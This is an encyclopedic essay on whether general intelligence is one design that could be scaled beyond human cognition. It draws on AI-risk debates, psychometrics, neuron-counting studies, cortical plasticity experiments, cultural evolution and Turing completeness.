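# Whether general intelligence is a single design that can be scaled beyond human cognition

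## What the question asks

General intelligence is the capacity to learn and solve problems in many unrelated fields, including fields for which a creature has no inborn skill, as medicine, plumbing and algebra are for people. Researchers in artificial intelligence, psychology and philosophy disagree about what explains this capacity. Some think the human brain follows a single design, meaning one way of being organised and of learning, and that a mind of the same design with more neurons, speed or data would think far beyond the human level. Others think general intelligence is a collection of special abilities, most of which would have to be improved one at a time. Still others think human thought already lacks nothing essential, so better equipment would make it faster or more accurate without expanding what it can understand.

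The dispute reached a wide readership through *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine as intelligent as a person would probably lead before long to one far more intelligent. Much of the argument since then has gone past its target, because the statement that intelligence "scales" contains four claims:

1. Thinking in all fields comes from one design.
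2. Scaling that design, which means enlarging it or speeding it up without changing how it works, keeps producing better thinking.
3. Human beings are far below the highest level the design can reach.
4. Where improvement stops, the design is what stops it, and a better design would get further on the same task.

The last claim is the easiest to overlook. Headroom is the distance between human performance and the best performance possible on a task. Noughts and crosses has none, because two careful players always draw and more intelligence can't get either of them a better result. In a comment thread on the blog Astral Codex Ten, two readers took opposite sides on headroom, and each is right about some tasks. One asked what a superhuman ability to buy a winning lottery ticket would look like. The other argued that where performance lies on a spectrum, the spectrum presumably continues past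 us, since evolution was selecting for offspring and is unlikely to have reached the best possible performance by accident.

Late in 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that people only seem general to themselves. *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, an article in The Decoder, reported his evidence: people play chess badly compared with computers because they lack the memory and speed to explore the tree of possible moves. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied that brains are "extremely general" and can in principle learn anything computable. But he granted that even Magnus Carlsen, the leading chess player of his time, falls short of optimal play because his time and memory are limited. Both men therefore accept that chess can be played better than the best human plays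 it, and that the limit comes from the brain rather than the game, but they disagree about whether human thinking has one general design.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, argue his side at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They write that people are specialists in what evolution rewarded and cannot perceive their own blind spots. They also reject the idea that one architecture will serve for all of AI. They argue that a system with finite energy has less for each task the more tasks it takes on, so they would not expect the AI that folds proteins best to be the one that folds laundry. But they accept that methods that benefit from more computing power tend to beat methods built on expert knowledge, and they propose that the field aim for a system that can adapt to exceed people at anything people do. Their claim that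 there is no general intelligence is therefore not a prediction that machines will stop at the human level.

*Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, accepts all three claims: that there is a single design, that scaling it brings gains, and that humans are far from the ceiling. It argues that nearly all people have the general algorithm, but that the brain's limited computing power and its inability to rewrite our instincts hold it back. The comment defends a post, *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, that treats general intelligence as binary, something a system either has or lacks. A binary property still leaves room above us, because two minds can both have it and differ enormously in what they achieve with it. Someone who denies this, and holds that a mind with the right design has all that matters, accepts the first claim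 and rejects the third.

### One method or many

The LessWrong essay *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* states the single-design claim in a form from which predictions can be drawn. According to the compact hypothesis, one non-composite method (a method that does not consist of many narrower ones) can work efficiently on most real-world problems. Without the efficiency requirement, random search would qualify, since it eventually solves any problem with a finite number of candidate answers. According to the ensemble hypothesis, no non-composite method works on most real-world problems, or any that do are hopelessly slow, and a generally intelligent mind relies on many narrow methods that it selects, combines or builds as needed.

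The hypotheses differ on what happens when a mind improves in one field. If the compact hypothesis is true, a better way of predicting share prices should also help with epidemics and elections, because the same algorithm is at work in all of them. If the ensemble hypothesis is true, a mind must learn to predict in each field separately. The essay's author argues that in many fields each further gain in accuracy earns less than the one before, so if gains do not carry over between fields, the return on a cleverer mind flattens out, possibly before anyone finds a strongly superhuman one worth paying for. The author limits this result to settings that resemble betting at odds, such as selling insurance, and concedes that a small lead can be worth a great deal where the winner takes most of the prize. A reader asked why a machine that can run in parallel could not simply learn all the fields.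 It seems to me that this objection fails only if learning a field takes a lot of resources, and the ensemble hypothesis by itself does not specify how much it takes.

The reader's objection fails only if learning each field takes a lot of resources, and the ensemble hypothesis includes no estimate of how many it takes.

The author leans towards the ensemble hypothesis, mainly because of evidence from the brain. Damage to one region of the visual cortex can leave adults unable to tell faces apart while they still recognise objects, and a much rarer defect has the opposite effect. Babies of six months distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they do better with human faces. A fully general recogniser should not narrow in this way. In people born blind, however, the visual cortex takes on other work, such as reading Braille, which suggests a method of learning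 that depends little on what is being learned.

A mathematical argument supports the same conclusion, though less strongly than its popularity suggests. The "no free lunch" theorems show that, averaged over all possible problems, no search method does better than any other, including random guessing. That average includes problems with no pattern, but the real world has patterns. The author therefore expects compact methods to do better the more exploitable structure reality contains. One commenter doubted even this, comparing a broad hill under a layer of noise with a flat plain that has a hundred tall spikes. The plain has a great deal of structure, but a climber has to find each spike separately.

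The same commenter pointed out that two hypotheses are too few. A mind might apply one process to everything, have a fixed set of specialized processes, or have a general ability to build specialized processes for new kinds of task. People look most like a mixture of the last two. The author replied that the ensemble hypothesis had always meant a mind that builds specialized processes, and that a better builder learns new fields faster without becoming more accurate in the fields it already knows. This concession weakens the economic argument considerably, because learning every new field faster is a general improvement, and the one that matters most for fields nobody has mastered yet.

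### Whether minds can be ranked

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a related but wider division. Intelligence realists believe that intelligence is the same universal process in every system, that science can discover this process, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists believe that intelligence consists of many different processes, that each makes sense only in its own surroundings, and that no common standard can rank them.

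Desert ants find their way home by keeping a running tally of distance and direction. This method would fail in a forest full of obstacles, where navigating by landmarks would work better. A realist says that ants and people are solving the same problem, path planning under uncertainty, by different means. A pluralist says that "path planning" is an observer's description of two different activities. More data on ants will not settle this disagreement. Oldenburg and colleagues note that the two camps also interpret the same AI results in opposite ways, with realists seeing a failure that more scale will repair and pluralists seeing a mismatch of kind. They acknowledge that pluralism has a problem, because if every strategy that suits its surroundings counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything.

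Researchers can also mix the positions, for instance by believing in one underlying process while testing abilities field by field. Whether minds can be ranked on a single scale is a separate question from whether one process underlies their abilities. A decathlon combines ten different events and still produces a winner, but only because officials have agreed on a points table. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that for any formula that turns a mind's many abilities into one score, another formula is about as plausible and gives a very different result. This counts against a single scale but leaves open whether a machine could surpass humans in every ability.

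### The general factor and the comparison with strength

Among people, a single score does carry information. The psychologist Charles Spearman found that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Marks in French and English correlated at 0.67, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. He could also compute a central score from all the marks, which correlated with French even more closely, at 0.88. Psychologists call the factor behind such scores the general factor, or *g*. In the simplest model, each test result is the sum of a contribution from *g* and a part specific to that test. The correlation between two tests then equals the product of their correlations with *g*, so two tests that each correlate with *g* at 0.8 should correlate with each other at 0.64. Realists tend to regard *g* as a real capacity, while pluralists tend to regard it as a useful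 statistical summary.

In Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), Scott Alexander compares intelligence with strength and thinks we can speak of more or less of either without believing it has an essence. To call the boxer Mike Tyson stronger than Alexander's grandmother is to say that he would beat her at lifting, wrestling, gripping and much else. The word is useful because people who are strong in one of these ways tend to be strong in the others. Closer comparisons, such as whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger or Einstein was cleverer than Beethoven, may have no answer. Alexander gives a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, and 0.76 between the grip strengths of a person's two hands. His argument does not depend on the exact figures. A correlation of 0.72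 means that one score accounts for about half the variance in the other, so some excellent writers can still be bad at mathematics.

The comparison with strength justifies using the word "intelligence", but it gives little support to the claim that intelligence is a single design. Strength belongs to many separate muscles, which vary together because exercise and testosterone act on all of them. Alexander's list of reasons why mental abilities correlate includes schooling, nutrition and exposure to lead, any of which could raise or lower many distinct abilities at once. A collection of separate parts can therefore have a general factor, and the parts can even all improve together if they draw on a common resource.

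Correlations among human test-takers also do not show that other kinds of minds have the same pattern, because the people tested all share one kind of brain. Skill at multiplying large numbers suggests other abilities in a person but not in a pocket calculator. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore accept that IQ puzzles may reflect some wider capacity "in one species" but refuse to extend the inference to machines. Alexander also considers animals and language models, noting that humans outdo chimpanzees, cows and fish on both halves of the SAT, and that GPT-4 outdid GPT-2. But GPT-2 and GPT-4 belong to one family of language models, and he makes an exception for birds' inborn navigation. His evidence better supports correlated gains within a line of related minds than between unrelated ones.

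### Davis's objection and the replies

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objects in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014) that the differential equations for the growth of intelligence in Bostrom's book treat it as a one-dimensional quantity with practically no upper bound. Davis writes that Bostrom would call this a simplification, but that the argument depends on it, especially where it predicts a quick move from human to superhuman intelligence. We can measure brain size, memory and processing speed, but we do not know how they relate to intelligence, and they seem to explain little of the difference between one person and another. Alexander's figure of about 0.2 for the correlation between brain size and intelligence in people is consistent with this, since a correlation of that size accounts for only 4 percent of the variance.

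Davis also doubts that more intelligence brings proportionately more power. Brains grew for a long time before humans appeared, without any effect like the one humans have had. He suggests that a supercomputer may be to us what an elephant is to a mouse.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) that Bostrom had offered his equations as illustrations and that the reasoning works without a single scale. MIRI cites a version by the philosopher David Chalmers, who argues that if we can build systems that program better than we do, if those systems can build still better programmers, and if programming ability is correlated with various reasoning abilities, then those abilities should all rise steeply unless something prevents it. This version doesn't need a single measure of intelligence,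 but it still needs gains in programming to carry over to other kinds of thought. The compact and ensemble hypotheses disagree about that carry-over, and MIRI lists it among the questions on which Bostrom's conclusion depends.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take up the objection again on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?* They answer no, and cite Davis for the criticism. They grant that more hardware may not always yield a smarter machine, that more intelligence may not always yield more power, and that progress can meet bottlenecks. But they deny that any of this places a barrier close to the human level, since people outclass chimpanzees even though animal intelligence is not a single quantity either.

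This answers Davis on the narrow point that one mind can be far ahead of another even if no scale measures the distance. It does not show that a mind could be that far ahead of ours. MIRI had dismissed the example of the elephant and the mouse, arguing that a machine's advantages would have little in common with the differences between mammals' brains. If so, the example of the chimpanzee is also weak evidence.

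## The human brain as an enlarged primate brain

To learn about scaling by comparing humans with chimpanzees, we need to know how the human brain changed after the two lineages split. If evolution mostly added neurons to an existing design, then human thought is a product of scaling. The human brain is better evidence for the ensemble hypothesis if evolution added new parts that do new kinds of thinking.

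Brain size alone doesn't explain differences in intelligence between species. Elephants and several whales have larger brains than ours, and according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, a cow's brain is well over 100 times the size of a mouse's, although the cow is no cleverer. Biologists therefore came to rely on the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with that expected for a mammal of its body size. Humans rank first, with a brain seven to eight times as large as expected. But capuchin monkeys rank above gorillas, even though gorillas do better on cognitive tests. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argued that researchers had been using brain size as a proxy for the number of neurons, and that it is a poor one.

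### Counting neurons

The usual way to count neurons is to cut the brain into thin slices, count the cells in small samples and multiply. This is laborious, and because the density of neurons varies across the brain, poorly chosen samples can make the count wrong. Herculano-Houzel and her colleague Roberto Lent published an alternative in 2005. As she explained to Luke Muehlhauser (2014), in the interview *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size*, it turns the brain into soup. Detergent dissolves the tissue but leaves the cell nuclei intact, and shaking spreads them evenly through the liquid. Since every brain cell has exactly one nucleus, counting the stained nuclei in a few drops gives the number of cells in the whole brain. A second stain marks NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of neurons, which distinguishes neurons from other cells. Counting the cells in a human-sized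 brain this way takes about a month. The method destroys all information about where the cells were, and it misses a few kinds of neurons that lack NeuN, though there are too few of these neurons to change the totals much.

The counts showed that different orders of mammals pack their neurons differently. Among rodents, brain mass grows roughly as the number of neurons raised to the power 1.55, so a rodent brain with ten times the neurons is about 35 times as heavy. Among primates the exponent is about 1.06, so a brain with ten times the neurons is only about 11 times as heavy. A capuchin monkey's 52-gram brain has 3.7 billion neurons, more than twice the 1.6 billion in the 75-gram brain of a capybara, a giant rodent. Herculano-Houzel used these scaling rules to calculate what a brain of human size should contain and compared the results with the average of four human brains.

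| Brain | Mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodent brain enlarged to human size (predicted) | 1.5 kg | 12 billion | 2 billion |
| Primate brain enlarged to human size (predicted) | 1.5 kg | 93 billion | 25 billion |
| Human (counted) | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant (counted, one animal) | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

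She concluded that the human brain is a "linearly scaled-up primate brain", remarkable only for how many neurons it has. The total number of neurons is close to what the scaling rules for primates predict for a brain of our size. But the cortex, the folded outer layer that does most of what we call thinking, has about a third fewer neurons than those rules predict, so what makes us special is not an unusually high number of cortical neurons for our brain size.

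*The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) later provided a harder test. Herculano-Houzel had predicted that an elephant would have fewer neurons than a human. It has three times as many, but 97.5 percent of them are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which helps to control movement, and she suspects that controlling the trunk requires them. She then revised her hypothesis to say that the number of neurons in the cortex limits cognitive ability. That is plausible, but she made the change after seeing the result, and whales may not fit the new version either. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, a 2024 review, gives 6 to 11 billion cortical neurons for whales and elephants. But Heidi Mortensen and colleagues, using the slicing method in 2014, found about 37 billion in the long-finned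 pilot whale, roughly twice the human number.

The figure of 86 billion neurons for the human brain is less certain than its popularity suggests. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) points out that it comes from the brains of four men, so few that the average for all men could lie between 73 and 99 billion. Lent's own group later used the method on five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, with a plausible range of 61 to 73 billion. The ranges barely touch, and nobody knows whether age, sex, brain size or laboratory practice explains the gap. *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025) defends the original number. The dispute matters little for the question of design. The women's brains weighed 1.29 kilograms on average, for which the primate rule predicts about 81 billion neurons. Their average count is some 17 percent lower than that, but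 still several times what a rodent brain of that weight would have. The human brain clearly belongs with the primates, but the claim that it has exactly the expected number of neurons rests on very few brains.

A neuron count also leaves out how neurons connect and the relative sizes of the brain's parts. Muehlhauser asked Herculano-Houzel about an analysis by Jeroen Smaers and Christophe Soligo, in which overall brain size was closely tied to only about a quarter of the variation in brain structure among primates. Great apes and humans also stood out for their investment in particular structures, including the wiring of the prefrontal cortex, which is active in planning. She saw no conflict, because a part can grow faster than its neighbours and still have the usual number of neurons for its mass. Her answer is correct, but it limits "scaled-up" to how densely neurons fill the tissue, and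 brains that match in this respect can still differ in organisation.

More recent work has found some changes that seem unique to humans. In 2022, Anneline Pinson and colleagues reported that the modern human version of a gene called TKTL1, which differs from the Neanderthal version in one amino acid, makes the developing cortex produce more neurons. Critics replied that some living people carry the older version. In 2021, Lou Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues compared large cortical neurons from ten mammals, from shrews to people, and found that the human ones have fewer ion channels (the pores that carry a neuron's electrical currents) than expected for their size. The gene would be another way to enlarge the brain, while having fewer channels is a change in the neurons themselves and may save energy. Neither discovery looks like a new structure for thinking, but it is hard to tell a human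 specialisation from a by-product of having a bigger brain, as *Human brain evolution writ large and small* (2012) acknowledges.

### One cortex or many specialised areas

In 1978 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the human cortex, consists of small vertical columns of neurons that all carry out the same basic operation. The neocortex looks much the same under the microscope whether it serves sight, touch or movement, and Mountcastle suggested that a region is visual only because it receives signals from the eyes. If he was right, the cortex comes close to what the compact hypothesis describes, because one method would handle every subject and more cortex would add more of the same processing.

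If the proposal is right, auditory cortex that receives signals from the eyes should learn to process visual information. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested this in ferrets, which are born while the nerve fibres from their eyes are still growing. In newborn ferrets, they removed the places where these fibres normally end and cut off sound signals to the auditory thalamus, which relays them to the cortex. The fibres from the eyes grew into the auditory thalamus, which then passed visual signals on to the auditory cortex.

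When the ferrets had grown up, cells in their auditory cortex responded to light. Like cells in the visual cortex, many responded most strongly to lines at a certain angle or movement in a certain direction, and neighbouring cells responded to neighbouring parts of the scene. In 2000, Jitendra Sharma, Alessandra Angelucci and Sur found that cells responding most strongly to the same angle also formed clusters like those in the visual cortex, though less orderly.

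Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur then asked whether the animals experienced the signals as sight or as sound. They used ferrets with only one rewired hemisphere and taught them to go to one spout for a reward after a flash and to another after a noise. During training, the flashes reached only the normal hemisphere. When the researchers later showed a flash to the rewired hemisphere alone, the ferrets went to the spout for light. They stopped responding to such flashes after the researchers destroyed the rewired cortex. The results support the idea that different areas of cortex share a way of learning, although the ferrets' eyesight through the rewired cortex was poorer than normal. Seeing and hearing are also more alike than either is like planning or algebra.

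Something similar happens in people without surgery. In 1996, Norihiro Sadato's group scanned blind people as they read Braille and found activity in the visual cortex. This activity might have been a side effect, so a year later Leonardo Cohen and colleagues disrupted the region with magnetic pulses. Readers who had been blind from an early age began to make mistakes, but sighted people feeling raised letters did not, which means the blind readers' visual cortex contributed to their reading.

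The cortex is less uniform than Mountcastle's followers thought. Researchers in 1980 estimated that all mammals have about 147,000 neurons beneath every square millimetre of cortex, a constancy that identical columns would require. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues instead found averages of about 10,800 in the elephant, 80,000 in humans and 123,000 in the squirrel monkey. *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex* also reports quantitatively different zones within the mouse's cortex. These differences rule out a cortex that grows by adding copies of one standard column, though circuits with different numbers of neurons may still learn by the same rules.

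The stronger evidence against a single method comes from specialised brain areas. Brain damage can cause face blindness, and Morris Moscovitch and colleagues described a rare case of the opposite. A man known as C.K. could not identify many everyday objects by sight, yet he recognised faces as well as anyone. Since damage can remove either ability without the other, the two must depend on at least partly separate machinery.

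But a single learning method can produce separate machinery in the adult brain by learning different things. Reading is the clearest example. Literate people have an area that responds especially to written words, in nearly the same place in everyone, although writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have built an area for it. Infants' loss of skill at recognizing monkey faces between six and nine months also fits this pattern. Olivier Pascalis and colleagues found in 2005 that babies who regularly looked at pictures of monkey faces during those months kept the skill. Infants' recognition narrows because of what they see, as expected of a learner that devotes its capacity to the faces it encounters.

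Experience can't be the whole explanation, however. In 2020, N. Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues had people who were blind from birth touch 3D-printed faces, and the brain area that specialises in faces in sighted people responded in them too. Something about the area's location, perhaps its connections to other regions, prepares it for faces even in people who have never seen one.

The division into areas may also be a result of brain size. The theoretical neurobiologist Mark Changizi told Scientific American that larger brains need more areas because they can't connect every neuron to as many others as a small brain can. They group neurons that do similar work and connect them densely, so they need fewer long connections between groups. If he is right, we can't infer much about how many methods of thinking a brain has by counting its specialised areas. The cortex as a whole looks like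 a general learner that starts with useful biases and develops specialised areas as it learns. That is closer to one design than to a fixed collection of abilities, but the cortex is only part of the brain, and the evidence comes mostly from research on the senses.

### The argument from the chimpanzee

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated some six or seven million years ago, a short time in evolution, and the two brains are still much alike. Yet people have flown to the moon, while the survival of chimpanzees depends largely on human choices. The argument from the chimpanzee is that a modest change in the brain produced an enormous gain in power, so another modest change could do the same. Scott Alexander offers a tentative version in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). He suggests that if evolution made people so much more intelligent so quickly, intelligence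 must be easy to scale once it reaches a certain level, much as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding hydrogen.

Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) estimates that chimpanzees have 28 billion neurons and gorillas 33 billion, roughly a third as many as humans. But gorillas, in turn, have about three times as many as baboons, which is a problem for the argument because nobody thinks that gorillas surpass baboons as far as we surpass gorillas.

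Herculano-Houzel suggests why the later enlargement might have brought more. Neurons work in combination, so ability could rise exponentially with their number, or it could jump when the number passes some threshold. If ability rises exponentially, the next tripling should bring even more than the last. But if our ancestors crossed a threshold, that gain may come only once, and further growth could bring gains as modest as those between baboon and gorilla. We can't tell which is right by studying living primates, because none has more neurons than we have.

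Herculano-Houzel estimates from the size of fossil skulls that Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis*, an earlier human species, had 76 to 90 billion neurons, which is within the range of living people. Brains with about as many neurons as ours therefore existed for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone farmed, wrote or built a city. This is another difficulty for the argument, because nearly all the power it attributes to the human brain came later, with no further increase in neurons.

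The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people are not clever enough by themselves to invent what they need to survive in most places. In his account, they depend on techniques that earlier generations found by trial and error, and they are good at copying these faithfully, even when they don't understand why the steps work. Small improvements can then accumulate over centuries into tools and customs that no individual could have devised.

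One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They learned from the local Yandruwandha people that the spore cases of a fern called nardoo were edible, but not how to prepare them safely. They ate several pounds of it a day, grew weaker, and died in a region where the Yandruwandha lived well. The explorers had the same kind of brain as the Yandruwandha and lacked only their inherited knowledge.

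Esther Herrmann and colleagues found a similar division in 2007, when they gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees in tasks about space, quantity and cause, but scored about twice as high as the apes in social tasks, such as copying a demonstrated solution or following another's gaze. Children of that age already know some language and have had years of human care, so the test doesn't isolate inborn ability. But it suggests that children become more capable than apes largely by learning from others.

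A forum post, *Limits to Learning*, takes Henrich's account too far. It claims that the difference in individual intelligence between people and chimpanzees is "small to none", and that a cat's brain could be as good a language model as GPT-4 if someone could set its connections directly. But being surrounded by human culture isn't enough for a chimpanzee to absorb it. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee called Gua at home beside their baby son. She learned to do many things at least as early as he did but never learned to speak, and later attempts to teach other chimpanzees achieved only a few words. The post itself grants that evolution has prepared human brains to imitate, which is an important difference between an individual human and an individual chimpanzee.

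The human brain depends on culture, which also helped it grow. Cooked food yields more energy than raw food, and Herculano-Houzel thinks our ancestors could feed so many neurons only after they had learned to cook. A larger brain could then learn and pass on more, which made an even larger brain worth having. The contributions of neurons and culture therefore can't be neatly separated.

Henrich's account weakens the argument from the chimpanzee. A modest change in the brain led to an enormous gain in power, but it did so by starting a process that then ran for thousands of years, and a species can start that process only once. Our history therefore doesn't show that a second change of the same size would have an equally large effect. The account still leaves room for better minds, because a mind that learned faster, forgot less and noticed more would add to a culture faster than we do. *Limits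 to Learning* argues that machines, too, will need to gather knowledge through trial and error in the real world. That is a good reason to expect them to take time, but it doesn't imply a level at which they would have to stop.

### The spread among people

Eliezer Yudkowsky also argues from the similarity between brains, and concludes that human intelligence should span only a narrow band on the scale of possible minds. By any objective measure, such as neuron count or brain structure, he argues, the difference between an ordinary person and Einstein is tiny compared with the difference between a mouse and a chimpanzee. A machine that took years to advance from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee might then go from the level of an ordinary person to that of Einstein in a day.

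Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, argues in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) that the similarity of human brains does not show that AI would advance quickly from the level of the least capable people to that of the most capable. She compares brains to a yard full of nearly identical rocket cars, some of which reach hundreds of miles an hour while others barely crawl. An amateur who has built a car almost as fast as the slowest might expect to match the fastest soon, because the cars in the yard differ so little. But the slow ones may be fast cars with broken fuel tanks. Repairing one takes an afternoon because nearly all the design work is already done, while improving the amateur's car to the same speed might take two centuries. Similarly, the cleverest people may have the same design as everyone else, with fewer faults. Grace adds that a dead person's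 brain closely resembles a living one, yet AI surpassed the abilities of the dead long ago and did not quickly reach those of the living.

Grace's main candidate for the faults is harmful mutations. Every child is born with a few dozen mutations that neither parent had. Most do nothing, but some damage a gene that the brain needs, and natural selection removes these only gradually, as their carriers leave fewer descendants. Mutation and selection eventually balance. If a harmful mutation arises in a gene with probability *u* per generation and reduces its carriers' offspring by a fraction *s*, then about *u*/*s* of all copies of the gene will have it at any time. If *u* is one in 100,000 and *s* is 1 percent, that is one copy in a thousand. Since thousands of genes affect the brain, everyone carries some damage, and some people carry more than others. The size of this variation depends on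 how often harmful mutations arise and how much harm they do. We would see it whether the design was easy or almost impossible to improve, so Grace argues that it is very weak evidence about how hard it is to build a better mind.

The genetic evidence supports her in part. "Broken copies" fairly describes some of the variation in intelligence, but applying it to the rest is a guess. In 2018, David Hill and colleagues compared relatives in a large Scottish sample and estimated that more than half of the inherited differences in intelligence came from variants that standard genetic surveys miss. These variants are mostly rare, as harmful mutations should be. In 2023, Chia-Yen Chen and colleagues found that rare damaging changes in eight genes were associated with lower test scores among several hundred thousand British adults. Common variants also matter. Jeanne Savage and colleagues linked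 205 regions of the genome to intelligence in a 2018 study of about 270,000 people, and common variants together accounted for about a fifth of the differences between people. Each has a minute effect, and nobody knows how many are faults and how many are trade-offs with other traits. Upbringing, schooling and health add differences that are not genetic.

Grace's argument implies that if everybody carries some damage, an undamaged copy of the human design would think better than anyone who has ever lived. This favours scaling's supporters, because the design could then perform better without any new ideas. The physicist Stephen Hsu has calculated that genetic engineering taken to its limit could produce people a hundred standard deviations above the average. He gets this figure by adding up tiny effects far beyond any combination that has ever occurred, and Alexander compares it with a food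 supplement that would make you five light years tall. It is more believable that such engineering would raise intelligence than that it would raise it by that much.

Alexander also objects that mutations explain why people vary in intelligence but not why this variation should be large compared with the difference between a mouse and a person. It seems to be large, because chess programs took decades to progress from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. He suggests that people may be so far above other animals that even the differences among us are large. In support, he notes that brain volume in a sample of 46 men ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a gap nearly as wide as the one between the smallest of these brains and a chimpanzee's.

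This comparison is weaker than it looks, because within a species a larger brain does not necessarily have more neurons. Herculano-Houzel warns against applying her rules to individuals. *When larger brains do not have more neurons* compared mice of the same age and found that those with larger brains did not have more neurons, and Goriely found no clear relation between brain mass and neurons in the five women. Evolution can still enlarge a brain by adding neurons. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* (Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues, 2019) found that in guppies bred for larger or smaller brains, the number of neurons had changed along with brain size.

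One of Grace's readers asked whether computers might quickly become better copies of whatever design they have. She answered that the most advanced AI is by definition the best anyone has managed to build, and that it would be odd for a field with so much effort behind it to have a good design and only broken examples of it. Her answer is persuasive for a system that already runs at full strength, but less so for one that its builders could simply make larger, since a small machine isn't necessarily broken.

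### What keeps a brain from growing

If more neurons helped our ancestors so much, something must have stopped their number from growing further, most obviously the energy they need. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day in every species measured. A human brain therefore uses 516, about a quarter of the body's total. Great apes already spend up to eight hours a day finding food and eating it. The 60 billion neurons that separate us from an ancestor with an orangutan-sized brain need another 360 kilocalories a day, which an ape's diet could hardly supply. This is why she gives cooking such importance, although clear evidence that people used fire regularly is much younger than the first large increases in brain size. Energy is mostly no longer a limit for people today, since a second brain's worth of neurons would need about as many kilocalories a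 day as a large hamburger contains.

The wiring is harder to scale up. Neurons in different parts of the cortex communicate through axons, long fibres that run through the white matter beneath it. In primates, the number of neurons with axons in the white matter grows only as the total number of cortical neurons raised to the power 0.84, while average fibre length grows as that total raised to the power 0.24. If a primate cortex had ten times the neurons, only seven times as many would have long-distance connections, the fibres would be about 1.7 times as long, and the white matter would take up 13 times the space. The larger brain would be less well connected, and white matter would fill a larger share of its volume.

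Longer fibres also delay signals. A thicker axon conducts faster, but doubling its width doubles its energy use and raises its speed by only about 40 percent. If the bundle that joins the two hemispheres were thick enough to prevent any delay, it would push the hemispheres apart and cancel the benefit. Delay seems to matter for thought, since some small studies have found that people with more direct connections between brain areas do better on tests of memory and intelligence. The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian told Scientific American that adding neurons very likely brings diminishing returns.

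Evolution could instead make the neurons smaller and pack them closer together, as it did in primates, but noise limits how small they can get. A neuron fires when enough of its ion channels open, and the channels are so small that heat can also open them at random. One channel opening by chance makes no difference in a thick axon, which has many channels, but it can set off a false signal in an axon about 150 to 200 nanometres wide, less than a hundredth of the width of a fine hair. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his colleagues calculated that the thinnest axons in the brain probably misfire about six times a second, and that slightly thinner ones would misfire more than a hundred times a second. Stiffer channels would be less noisy but would take more energy to open.

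All of these obstacles come from what neurons are made of, and a machine that learned as the cortex does would face the limits of its own material instead. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth finds the same basic arrangement in the circuits that honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals use for sight, smell and navigation, even though their brains are very different. He takes this as a further sign that brains have little room left to improve. When unrelated animals evolve the same solution, it is often about as good as their materials allow. It may also be the solution that evolves most easily, because evolution proceeds by small changes to working animals rather than by new designs.

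## The universal computer and the claim that human thought is already complete

Energy, wiring and noise limit how much a brain can hold and how fast it can work. Some people think minds differ only in these limits. In their view, human thought is already complete, meaning that the human mind lacks no kind of thought and improvement can only add speed, memory or accuracy. They take the idea from computers, which did become complete in a similar sense very early in their history.

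### Turing's threshold

In 1936, when a "computer" was still a person who did sums for a living, the mathematician Alan Turing asked what such a person needs to do a calculation. He answered with an imaginary machine that has a paper tape, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each combination of symbol and internal state, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Different tables do different tasks, such as adding numbers or sorting names.

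A table of rules can itself be written as a string of symbols on a tape. Turing designed a single machine, the universal machine, that reads the table of any other machine from its tape and then does whatever that machine would do. This is why a phone needs new software rather than new circuits to become a calculator or a chess opponent. A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory.

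Very simple systems pass this test. Konrad Zuse's Z3, which he built from telephone relays in Berlin in 1941, took most of a second to add two numbers and could store only 64 numbers. In 1998 the computer scientist Raúl Rojas proved that the Z3 was Turing-complete apart from its limited memory, though his method was too inefficient to be practical. The supercomputer El Capitan, installed in California in 2024, does more than 10^18 calculations a second, but a Z3 with unlimited time and memory could compute every function that El Capitan can.

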